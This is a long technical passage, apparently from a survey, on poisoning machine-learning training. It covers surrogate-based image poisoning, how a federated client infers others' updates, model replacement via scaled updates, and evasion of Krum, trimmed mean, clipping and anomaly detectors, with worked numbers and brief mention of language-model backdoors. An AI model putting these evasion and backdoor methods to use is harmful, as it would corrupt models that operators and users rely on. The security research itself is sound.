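In these tests, the researchers supplied the entire dataset. They knew the clean images, and their surrogates were trained on the same collection as the target models. A supplier who contributes a few pictures to someone else's dataset lacks these advantages.

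### Restricting one kind of knowledge at a time

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, had already measured what happens when the attacker's knowledge of the data is incomplete. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: the attributes of an example that the attacker knows the model uses. A malware detector may combine the permissions an app requests, which anyone can read, with a reputation score that only the company knows.
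- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method, including the architecture and parameters.
- Instances: the training examples available to the attacker.
- Leverage: the features that the attacker can modify.

Features, algorithm and instances describe what the attacker can observe, while leverage describes what the attacker can modify. The framework does not cover when the attacker learns something, so it cannot distinguish a supplier who sees a model once from a participant who receives a new copy every round.

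Suciu and colleagues tested the framework with their own attack, StingRay. It starts from examples that already have the desired label and resemble the target, and copies some of the target's features into them. It keeps adding such examples until a surrogate trained on them misclassifies the target. For example, the developer of a malicious Android app could add ten of its features, such as requests for certain permissions, to harmless apps. A detector trained on these apps would learn to associate the features with harmless software.

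The attack needs the altered apps to receive the labels the attacker wants, but the attacker does not assign those labels. To test whether this would happen, Suciu and colleagues built thousands of altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of the altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% were also labeled harmless.

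They then restricted the attacker's knowledge or leverage in attacks on an image classifier, with 100 targets per setting, and an Android malware detector, with 1,717. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the hidden model. It counts only attacks that had worked on the attacker's surrogate, because the attacker would not have launched the others.

| What was restricted | Image classifier | Malware detector |
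|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Instances | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Leverage | 70–78% | 32% |

The attack on the malware detector weakened most when the attacker didn't know all the features the detector used. Knowing only about a tenth of the training apps cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 27%, whereas knowing only a fifth of the features left it at 3%, even though 79% of those attacks succeeded on the surrogate. A surrogate gives an attacker feedback that a blind attacker lacks, but this feedback can be badly wrong.

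The result for the image classifier was very different. None of the restrictions clearly mattered, since differences of a few points could be chance with only 100 targets. But the attacker in this experiment had unusually strong write access. Suciu and colleagues took a network they had already trained and updated it with batches in which an eighth, a half or all of the images were poison. An attacker with that much control over the last steps of training may not need an accurate surrogate. Keeping the model secret might still help against someone who supplies a small share of the data at the start.

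An attack can also fail because the attacker can change only some of the features, even if it knows everything about the system. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that used tweets and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. A fully informed attacker that could change only the tweet-based features succeeded 6% of the time. Against a predictor of data breaches, a fully informed attacker succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where it had less control over the features.

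### The same attacks under common conditions

By 2020, several papers had reported high success rates for poison that looks natural and has correct labels, but they differed in their networks, training settings and limits on pixel changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated four of these attacks under their original conditions and got success rates of 69% to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for each.

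Small changes often made the attacks much less successful. Data augmentation cut the success rate of the feature collision attack from 92% to 51%, and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Both fell below 20% when the target models had a different architecture from the surrogate. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for, so the bag in the security example would have to appear almost exactly as expected.

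Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same data and a pixel limit of 8 for every attack. When they trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch with 500 poisoned images, the attack from *Witches' Brew* succeeded 26% of the time. The other five attacks each succeeded less than 3% of the time. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues had tested it on ResNet-18 with a looser pixel limit of 16, and it succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 90% for their own attack.

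These rates are far below those of the crude backdoors in language models, which needed a few hundred documents and no surrogate. But the image attacks were harder, because they could use neither wrong labels nor a trigger at test time. An attacker with an easier goal loses much less by not seeing the model.

### When the starting model is public

Many operators adapt a public base model to their own task instead of training from scratch. A data supplier can download the same base model, so the operator's model is only partly hidden, unlike in the cases so far.

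In the simplest form of adaptation, the operator freezes the base model and trains only a new final layer. The frozen part is then a feature extractor, a function $f$ that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The convex polytope attack exploits this. The attacker uses its own copy of $f$ to adjust the poison pictures $x_1, \dots, x_J$ until the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

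$$f(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j\, f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j = 1$$

Suppose the operator's final layer learns to classify every poison picture by its correct label, say "dog". If the layer scores dog against some other class as $w \cdot f(x) + b$, this score is positive for each poison picture. The target's score is

$$w \cdot f(x_t) + b = \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j \big(w \cdot f(x_j) + b\big) > 0$$

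so the model also classifies the target as a dog. The attacker doesn't need to know $w$, $b$ or the clean data, as long as the final layer fits the poison. In a real attack, the first equation holds only approximately, because the pixel limit restricts how far the features can move. If the operator uses a different $f$, the equation may not hold at all.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much the attacker gains from having the right $f$. On CIFAR-10, they froze a feature extractor and trained a final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The operator's extractor was either the attacker's own or one with a different architecture that the attacker had not seen. They ran a similar test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

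| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye polytope is a variant that places the target's features near the centre of the poison's features. Its success fell by about a factor of ten when the operator used an extractor unknown to the attacker, even though the attacker could change the same number of images by the same amount. The drop therefore comes only from what the attacker could observe, but it doesn't isolate the value of knowing the parameters, because the unknown extractors also had different architectures. Two backdoor attacks with inconspicuous poison never exceeded 10% success, whether or not the extractor was known, so seeing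 the base model doesn't make every attack effective.

Public base models make possible a white-box data poisoner, an attacker who can inspect most of a model's parameters but can change only its training examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues left this attacker out of their scheme.

When the operator fine-tunes the whole model, the attacker has stale white-box access, knowing the starting parameters but not the later ones. The attacker's copy becomes less accurate as fine-tuning proceeds, but it can still be valuable. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker the exact starting parameters of a model that the operator then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and reached 100% success with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. Against models trained from scratch, 500 poisoned images had given 40 to 90% success.

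The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of knowing the parameters. A model that has already finished most of its training changes less than one that starts from random values, so its later behaviour is easier to predict with or without a copy. Huang and colleagues also followed an earlier paper's set-up, in which the operator pretrained and fine-tuned on the same image collection. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that people do not normally adapt models this way. When they used separate collections for the two stages, three of the four attacks they tested became less effective.

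These results all come from image classifiers, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly. Text doesn't allow such small changes, so an attacker optimising it has to search among whole tokens. The language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 described earlier did not optimise poison on a surrogate, so they don't measure how well optimised text would transfer to an unknown language model, or how much more effective it would be against a known one.

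Public information can still help an attacker write better poison for a language model. For instance, if the operator publishes its chat template, the attacker can avoid the guesswork that spoiled Hu and colleagues' sample conversations. More generally, a published training recipe may reveal the architecture, learning rate and data augmentation, and a public dataset lets the attacker train surrogates on much of the same clean data. Neither source reveals the operator's private data, and the recipe alone does not give the model's parameters at any point in training.

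Outsiders can query a model trained from scratch only when it is too late to change the poison. If the operator fine-tunes a publicly available model, outsiders can query that model beforehand, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo, and could also train a surrogate to imitate its answers. But they cannot observe how the model changes during fine-tuning.

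## What a federated client sees from round to round

A federated client can watch the model change during training. After one round, it has the global model it received, the local model it trained and the update it sent back. After many rounds, it has a series of global models and a record of its own updates. It can tell from a single global model how far training has progressed, and comparing two also lets it infer something about the other clients' updates.

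### Subtracting one global model from the next

Rearranging the formula for plain averaging shows that the difference between successive global models is the combined update:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

The client has both models on the left. It also knows one term on the right, its own update $\Delta_a$, and can subtract it. If the server's learning rate $\eta$ is 1, the average update of the other clients is

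$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \ne a}\Delta_i = \frac{m(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) - \Delta_a}{m-1}$$

Suppose ten clients, one of them an attacker, train a model with one parameter. In one round, the attacker sends an update of −0.6 and the parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.3. The ten updates average 0.3, so they add up to 3. Subtracting the attacker's −0.6 leaves 3.6, so the other nine clients sent 0.4 on average. In a real model, the attacker would repeat this calculation for each of the millions of parameters.

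The result doesn't reveal any individual update. All nine clients may have sent 0.4, or one may have sent 3.6 and the other eight 0. An attacker that controls several clients can subtract their updates to get the average of the honest clients' updates, but it cannot separate those updates from one another.

The attacker also learns the honest clients' total a round late, after it has sent its own update. It can use that total as a forecast for the next round. Suppose it wants to bring the parameter back from 2.3 to 2.0 and expects the honest clients to send another total of 3.6. It sends −6.6, because (3.6 − 6.6)/10 = −0.3. If the honest clients actually send 2.7, the parameter ends at 1.91. The forecast works as long as the honest updates change slowly from round to round. The attacker can also use the difference as feedback on its own earlier updates.

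### What spoils the subtraction

The client may not know how much weight the server gives each update. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one averaging rule as widely used in industry. That rule weights each client by its share of the data, and a client does not know how many examples the others have. If the attacker in the example held a quarter of the data, the weighted average of the other nine clients' updates would have been 0.6 instead of 0.4.

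A client may also not know how many clients there are. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the number of honest clients as a separate piece of knowledge. An attacker that lacks this number cannot feasibly estimate how its update would affect the loss over all clients, so it has to rely on the loss on its own data.

Robust aggregation rules cause a different problem, because the combined update is no longer an average of everything the clients sent. If the server in the example used a trimmed mean and discarded the attacker's −0.6 along with the largest update, the remaining eight clients sent 0.3 on average, but the attacker would wrongly calculate 0.4. The attacker would also miscalculate under the median rule, which takes the middle value of each parameter.

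Krum, another robust rule, can reveal more than averaging does. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains that Krum picks the local model closest to its neighbours and makes it the new global model. If a client knows that the server uses Krum, and the new global model differs from the local model it sent, it can tell that it has received another client's complete local model, but not whose.

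Some servers use momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next one. If the server carries over a share $\beta$ and $\eta = 1$, then

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t = \beta(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and the parameter rose by 0.2 in the previous round. Then 0.18 of the latest rise of 0.3 is carried over from that round, and only 0.12 is new. The other nine clients sent 0.2 on average, half of what the simple subtraction gives. A client that knows $\beta$ can make this correction unless it missed one of the last three global models.

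A server may also add random noise to the global model, or clients may add it to their updates, to protect privacy. The attacker does not know the noise, so cannot subtract it. If noise shifts the new parameter by up to 0.05 in either direction, the estimate of 0.4 becomes a range from about 0.34 to 0.46. Averaging over many rounds reduces the error but also makes changes in the honest clients' updates harder to detect. Secure aggregation does not prevent this estimation, because it limits what the server sees, and the attacking client uses only the combined result.

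### Gaps between rounds

If the server in a cross-device system draws 50 clients per round from a very large population, and the attacker controls a share $f$ of that population, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the attacker's devices is

$$1-(1-f)^{50}$$

An attacker who controls 0.01% of the devices takes part in about one in 200 rounds, and one who controls 0.1% takes part in about one in 20.

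Whenever the server does select one of these devices, the attacker has the current model, but probably no recent one to compare it with. If its previous copy is $k$ rounds old, the difference is the sum of $k$ combined updates:

$$\theta_{t+k}-\theta_t = \eta\sum_{s=t}^{t+k-1}\bar\Delta_s$$

where $\bar\Delta_s$ is the average update in round $s$. If the parameter rose from 2.0 to 3.0 over 20 rounds, it may have risen by 0.05 every time, or by 0.1 for ten rounds and then stopped. These two histories suggest different forecasts for the next round, and the attacker cannot tell them apart.

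To see the effect of a single round, the attacker needs a device in two consecutive samples. The attacker with 0.01% of devices has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of this in any given pair of consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues similarly calculate that if a server selects 10% of its clients per round, a particular client has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds. They use this figure to criticise attacks that assume repeated participation, but the same odds apply to an attacker that only wants to observe.

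These calculations treat the attacker's devices as one observer. In a population of a million phones, 0.01% is 100, and those 100 would have to share their copies of the model with one another. A phone working alone would take part about once in 20,000 rounds. *XFED* argues that communication between compromised devices is costly and makes the attack easier to detect, and proposes an attack in which they never communicate. Each device calculates an honest update, adds a perturbation in a direction fixed in advance, and uses the global models it has seen to set the perturbation's size.

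*XFED* illustrates the attack with malware on phones that help train a keyboard. But a single phone in a large population would rarely have received a recent earlier model, at least through training. Cross-silo clients would have what the method needs, because they take part in every round and receive every global model. Each difference they calculate covers exactly one round, and they always have the earlier models needed to correct for momentum. But an attacker would have to break into several organisations to control more than one of these clients, which *XFED* describes as extremely difficult.

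### Reconstructing the kind of data others hold

A global model also contains information about its training data. A client can extract some of that information with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic examples, and the discriminator scores them. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters so that its next examples score better.

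Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets*, applied this technique to poisoning, and *PoisonGAN* (2021) took it further. The attacker does not have to train a discriminator on other people's data, because a copy of the global model serves as one. If the clients are training a model to read handwritten digits, and the attacker has no 7s of its own, the attack runs as follows:

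1. The attacker joins as an ordinary client and keeps a copy of the global model.
2. It trains a generator to produce images that this copy classifies as 7s.
3. When it receives a newer global model, it replaces the copy and continues training the generator. The newer model has learned more from the other clients' real 7s, so it is a better judge.
4. The attacker labels the generated images as 1s, or adds a trigger and a label of its choice.
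5. It trains its local model on these images and sends the resulting update.

*PoisonGAN* reports that both versions of its attack, label flipping and the backdoor, worked in a prototype federated system. They let a client poison a class it has no examples of. Hao, Hussain and colleagues, in *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, point out that earlier security tests had assumed attackers knew how the data were distributed. They also have a participant use a GAN to generate a dataset similar to the other clients' data.

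The generator produces images that the global model classifies as 7s, but it does not recover anyone's records. The images may look like a typical 7 or like nothing a person would write. If only one client has 7s, the images may come to resemble that person's handwriting. If thousands of clients have them, the attacker learns roughly what a 7 looks like, which it could have learned from a public dataset. The method is therefore most useful where the other clients hold unusual data.

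The global models also leak information about particular records. In the membership inference experiments of Nasr and colleagues, repeated updates from the same training data were a key reason for the attack's accuracy. Averaging the updates removes some of this information. A server that saw each participant's parameters separately inferred membership correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a participant that saw only the combined result.

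### How much it helps to see the other updates

Even with the subtraction and the GAN, the attacker lacks the other clients' data and, under most rules, their individual updates. It may not know the aggregation rule either, though some operators publish theirs. Several researchers have measured how much more damage an attacker can do when given some of this information.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, 20 of 100 clients belonged to an attacker that wanted to lower the model's accuracy. In each round, the attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, and pushes it the other way. It maximises

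$$s^{\top}(\theta-\theta')$$

where $\theta$ is the global model that the round would produce without an attack, $\theta'$ is the one it produces under attack, and each entry of $s$ is 1 for a parameter that would have risen and −1 for one that would have fallen. How the attacker does this depends on the aggregation rule.

Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean that discards the 20 largest and 20 smallest values of each parameter. To push a parameter up, the attacker's 20 clients all send values slightly above the largest honest one. The server discards these values, but it also discards the 20 smallest honest values. It therefore averages only the 60 largest of the 80 honest values, and the result is too high. Even larger values would have the same effect on the average but would be easier to notice.

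Against Krum, the attacker makes its 20 local models almost identical. With 100 clients, Krum scores each model by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. Each malicious model has 19 neighbours at almost no distance, so it needs to be reasonably close to only 59 honest models. The attacker moves its models as far in the harmful direction as it can while Krum still selects one of them.

Fang and colleagues ran these attacks with two levels of knowledge. The fully informed attacker saw every client's data and local model, while the partly informed attacker saw only those of the 20 clients it controlled. The partly informed attacker first trained its clients' models honestly, then used them to estimate what the other 80 clients would send. It used the average of its models to estimate the direction in which each parameter would change, and their spread to estimate the largest and smallest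 honest values. Against the trimmed mean, for a neural network trained on handwritten digits, it got the direction right for 76% of the parameters, compared with about half for guessing. In a system half the size, with only ten clients to estimate from, it got 72% right.

The table shows the error rates for a logistic regression model trained on handwritten digits and a neural network trained on tissue images from cancer patients.

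| Model and rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Digits, median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Tissue, Krum | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tissue, median | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Fang and colleagues compared an attacker who saw every client's updates with a partly informed one who did not, across 15 combinations of model, data and aggregation rule. In 11 of them, the partly informed attacker caused more than 80% of the extra errors that the fully informed one did. Seeing everyone's updates made a much larger difference against the trimmed mean on digit data, where the partly informed attacker caused only about a quarter as many extra errors.

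The 20 compromised clients gave the attacker a good sample of the honest updates. An attacker with one client would have no comparable sample. It could instead estimate the directions from the difference between the last two global models, but under a trimmed mean that difference includes the effect of its own attack, which it could not simply subtract.

A real attacker would rarely see all the honest updates. Fang and colleagues included this case as an upper limit on the damage, and *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) calls the assumption strong and impractical. Chen and colleagues add that such an attacker may run out of time, even if it can read the other updates. Each round has a fixed length, and the server leaves out clients that respond too late. The attacker must wait for the slowest honest client, then calculate its own update and upload it before the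 round ends. The partly informed attacker avoids this problem because it trains its own clients and need not wait for anyone else.

### How much it helps to know the rule

Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who guess the aggregation rule wrongly. On the digits model, the partly informed attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 0.14 to 0.70, while the attack designed for the trimmed mean left it at 0.14. Against Krum, knowing the rule therefore mattered far more than seeing the other clients' updates. The median was less sensitive to a wrong guess. The trimmed-mean attack raised the median's error from 0.13 to 0.20, about as much as the attack designed for the median did.

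In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, varied both kinds of knowledge independently. Their attacker starts from an average of honest updates, $\bar\Delta$, and adds a perturbation $p$ multiplied by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$$

If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, it can simulate it and search for the $\gamma$ that does the most damage. Otherwise, it keeps its update within the normal spread of honest ones. One version limits the malicious update's distance from any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates. Many robust rules discard outliers, so an update within these limits has a fair chance of getting past a rule the attacker has never seen. An attacker that can't see the other clients' updates uses honest updates computed on its own devices instead.

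The next table gives their results for AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 by 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The attack columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. Where the attacker did not know the aggregation rule, they show the loss from the more damaging of two methods. Bulyan combines Krum's selection with a trimmed mean, and AFA discards updates whose direction differs too much from the average.

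| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows updates and rule | Knows rule only | Knows updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

Even the attacker that knew neither the rule nor the updates lowered the model's accuracy by at least 22 points under every rule. Knowing the rule made the biggest difference for AFA and Krum, and almost none for the median. The effect of seeing the updates is harder to read from the table. Under Krum, both attackers that knew the rule reduced the model to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing with ten classes, so the better informed one could not do more damage. With VGG11, a different network trained on the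 same images, seeing the updates raised the accuracy loss under Krum from 32.2 to 49.1 points.

Against Bulyan, the attacker that knew only the rule did less damage than the one that knew nothing. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so the attack designed for Bulyan must have been worse than the general one in these runs. Each figure is also an average of only three runs, with different random starting conditions. The table therefore compares particular attack methods and gives only a rough idea of how much the knowledge itself helps.

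Seeing the other updates helped the attacker more when clients had different kinds of data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also used a collection of handwriting divided among 3,400 clients, each with one person's writing, and selected 60 clients per round. Under Krum, the attacker that knew the rule lowered the model's accuracy by 30.0 points if it saw the honest updates and 2.9 if it did not. Under the median, the losses were 30.2 and 18.2 points. An attacker that can't see the honest updates has to estimate them from its own data, which works well when those data resemble everyone else's but poorly when they come from a few people's handwriting.

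Seeing the other clients' updates also helped the attacker more when the server selected only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round. With AlexNet and Krum, it then raised the loss from 15.8 to 34.0 points. This is probably because a round included only two malicious clients on average, so an attacker who couldn't see the other updates had to estimate them from a much smaller sample.

Later attacks use the sequence of global models to make up for some of the missing knowledge. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that try to make a model misclassify particular inputs, such as reading a 9 as an 8. It reports a success rate of about 90% for the main attack, which is designed for a known rule, and 76% for a version designed for an unknown rule, which is adjusted using the global models it receives.

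*XFED* gives the attacker even less information, since its compromised clients do not see one another's updates. It nevertheless reports that the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks in tests on six datasets. A server with some trusted data could mitigate the attack, though *XFED* argues that collecting such data goes against the purpose of federated learning. The new attack differs from the earlier ones in its method as well as in the information available to the attacker, so its success does not prove that the missing information is worthless. The same method might do more damage if the attacker could see the other updates.

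## What known parameters add and what write access adds

The federated attackers compared so far differed in what they knew about the other clients' updates and the aggregation rule, but they all had the current global model and could send any update. To measure how much either of these last two advantages contributes, a researcher has to remove one and keep the other.

### Working on the real parameters

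A client that holds $\theta_t$ can calculate its own loss $A$, and the slope of that loss, on the very model that the server is about to change. An outside data supplier has to do the same sums on a surrogate. If the other clients' updates roughly cancel out, an update $\Delta$ changes the attacker's loss by

$$A\Big(\theta_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\Delta\Big) - A(\theta_t) \approx \frac{\eta}{m}\,\nabla A(\theta_t)\cdot\Delta$$

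Among small updates of a given size, the one in the direction of $-\nabla A(\theta_t)$ lowers the loss most. A client that could not see the parameters could not calculate this direction. In a model with $d$ parameters, an update in a random direction would typically change the loss by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much, or about a thousandth as much for a million parameters, and would be as likely to raise the client's loss as to lower it.

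The client can also test its update before sending it, by adding $\frac{\eta}{m}\Delta$ to its copy of the global model and running the result on test inputs. An attacker planting the racing-stripe backdoor can see whether the model labels striped cars as birds and still recognises other cars. If the backdoor is weak, the attacker trains for longer and tries again. The test gives only an estimate, because the next global model will also include the other clients' updates.

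### Replacing the global model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out what a client must send to make the next global model equal a model $X$ of its own choosing. They call the attack model replacement. Putting $X$ in place of $\theta_{t+1}$ in the averaging formula gives

$$X = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{i\neq a}\Delta_i\Big)$$

and solving for the attacker's update $\Delta_a$ gives

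$$\Delta_a = \frac{m}{\eta}(X-\theta_t) - \sum_{i\neq a}\Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{m}{\eta}(X-\theta_t)$$

The approximation holds when the honest updates nearly cancel. This tends to happen late in training, when the model has learned what the clients' data have in common and each update mostly reflects the quirks of one client's data. The attacker therefore trains a backdoored model $X$ starting from $\theta_t$, subtracts $\theta_t$, and multiplies the difference by $m/\eta$ to offset the averaging.

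Suppose ten clients, one of them an attacker, train a model with one parameter. The server averages their updates and applies the result with a learning rate of 1, and the other nine updates sum to zero. The parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 5.0. The attacker sends 10 × (5.0 − 2.0) = 30, the server divides this by ten, and adding the resulting 3.0 brings the parameter to 5.0.

An attacker that wrongly believes the parameter stands at 1.5 sends 10 × (5.0 − 1.5) = 35, and the parameter lands on 5.5. In general, an attacker working from an outdated copy $\hat\theta$ ends up at

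$$\theta_t + (X - \hat\theta) = X + (\theta_t - \hat\theta)$$

so it misses by exactly as much as its copy was wrong. Other mistakes cost about as much in this example. If the attacker thinks there are eight clients instead of ten, it sends 24 and the parameter reaches 4.4. If the honest updates add up to 2 instead of 0, the parameter reaches 5.2.

A miss of this kind could weaken the attack more in a neural network, because the parameters work in combination, and a change that plants a backdoor in one set of parameters might not plant it in another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker always started from the current global model, so their results don't show how quickly an old copy becomes less useful.

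Now suppose the server clips every update to a size of at most 1. The attacker's update of 30 becomes 1, and the parameter moves only to 2.1. The attacker that believed the parameter was 1.5 does no worse, because the server also cuts its update of 35 to 1. A client that can see the parameter needs 30 clipped updates to reach 5.0, even if the honest updates keep cancelling.

### The first experiments

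Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks in 2018. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoors made the model label cars with a certain feature as birds. The second was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In both tasks, the attacker had to multiply its update by 100.

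One malicious client in a single round was enough to make the next global model produce the attacker's output on backdoor inputs almost 100% of the time, without reducing accuracy on the main task. In word prediction, the attacker could plant ten backdoors with one update, each working at least 90% of the time, while main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoors faded as honest clients continued training, but even a weak one triggered by a common phrase worked for more than 20 rounds.

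For comparison, other malicious clients used data poisoning alone, training on backdoor examples and sending the result without scaling it up. They failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. Over 100 rounds, data poisoning with 20% of the CIFAR-10 clients did about as well as model replacement with 1%. For word prediction, model replacement needed 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, to produce the chosen word half the time, while data poisoning needed 2.5%, or about 2,000. The paper's introduction gives 400 instead of 2,000, so data poisoning needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients.

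Both kinds of client started from the current global model and trained on backdoor examples, and they differed mainly in the multiplication by 100. Most of the gap must therefore come from write access. But the gap exaggerates how much less effective poisoned examples are than poisoned updates, because the data poisoners did not use their copies of the parameters to design better examples.

How long the backdoor lasted depended heavily on when it was planted. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the model quickly forgot backdoors planted at the beginning, when the honest updates were large and pointed the same way, but tended to keep those planted after the first 1,000 rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective near convergence but less realistic in practical systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had argued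 that waiting for convergence is no great obstacle, because operators keep training federated models after they converge and an attacker may get a chance to attack at any time.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) presented a similar attack a few months later, designed to make the model misclassify one chosen example. The attacker could minimise its loss at the global model it expected the server to produce, which forces training to find a large update by itself. It could instead train as if its local model would become the global one and then multiply the update by the number of clients, which worked much better. On a classifier of clothing images, the attack succeeded while the global model still reached good accuracy on everything else.

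According to the survey *Edge Intelligence* (2020), this attack also worked far from convergence and against Krum and the median. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the attacker has to take part in every round, because the large steps make the model soon forget the planted behaviour. They also report that the attack failed to converge on large networks.

A server that looks at individual updates could catch the plain version. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the malicious update gave itself away both by the accuracy of the resulting model and by the statistics of its values. They then made a stealthier version. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes it, the attacker adds terms to its loss that keep the accuracy acceptable and make the update's magnitudes resemble those of the other clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues do something similar with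 the loss

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on normal and backdoor examples, $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs the current parameters for this, since a model looks normal or unusual by comparison with the global model of that round.

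### When the server limits the update

If the server clips updates to a size $S$, the attacker can scale its backdoor only by

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X-\theta_t\rVert}$$

so it gains by finding a backdoored model close to $\theta_t$. The choice of backdoor affects this distance a great deal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the size of the scaled update needed for several variants of the pasta sentence. Making the model say "delicious" after "is" took an update of size 53.3, and the rarer word "palatable" took 89.5. The more popular word "amazing" took only 37.3, and replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" brought the size for "delicious" down to 26.7. An attacker that is free to choose its wording can therefore fit more of a backdoor under the limit.

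Another test combined clipping with random noise in rounds of 1,000 clients. The attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the clients in the round (5%). With the clipping limit at 15, five of the ten sentences no longer worked. The server sends the limit to every client, so the attacker knows it. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack entirely also made the model much worse at its main task.

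Under Krum, the attacker doesn't need to scale its update, because it only has to get its model chosen. Late in training, honest local models scatter around the global model $\theta_t$, so a model very near $\theta_t$ has the closest neighbours. In an experiment with 1,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them could submit a backdoored model near $\theta_t$ and have Krum select it with high probability. This attack needs only small updates, but the attacker must know $\theta_t$.

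The median protects against model replacement because one extreme value barely shifts it. But it also discards much of what honest clients with unusual data contribute. Replacing the average with the median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, even without an attack.

### What valid examples can produce

A data poisoner, unlike a client that writes its own update, is limited to what training on valid examples can produce. For a single training step, the possible gradients form nested sets:

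$$\{\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta) : (x,y)\in\mathcal{F}\} \;\subseteq\; \{\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta) : (x,y)\in\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Y}\} \;\subseteq\; \mathbb{R}^d$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains the examples the operator's system would accept, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. The middle set allows any numbers as input, and $\mathbb{R}^d$ contains every gradient a client could write for a model with $d$ parameters.

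A model with two parameters shows what the data poisoner loses. The model predicts a rating from 0 to 10 as $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and each input lies between 0 and 1. With the loss $\frac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, the gradient for one example is

$$(\theta\cdot x - y)\,(x_1, x_2)$$

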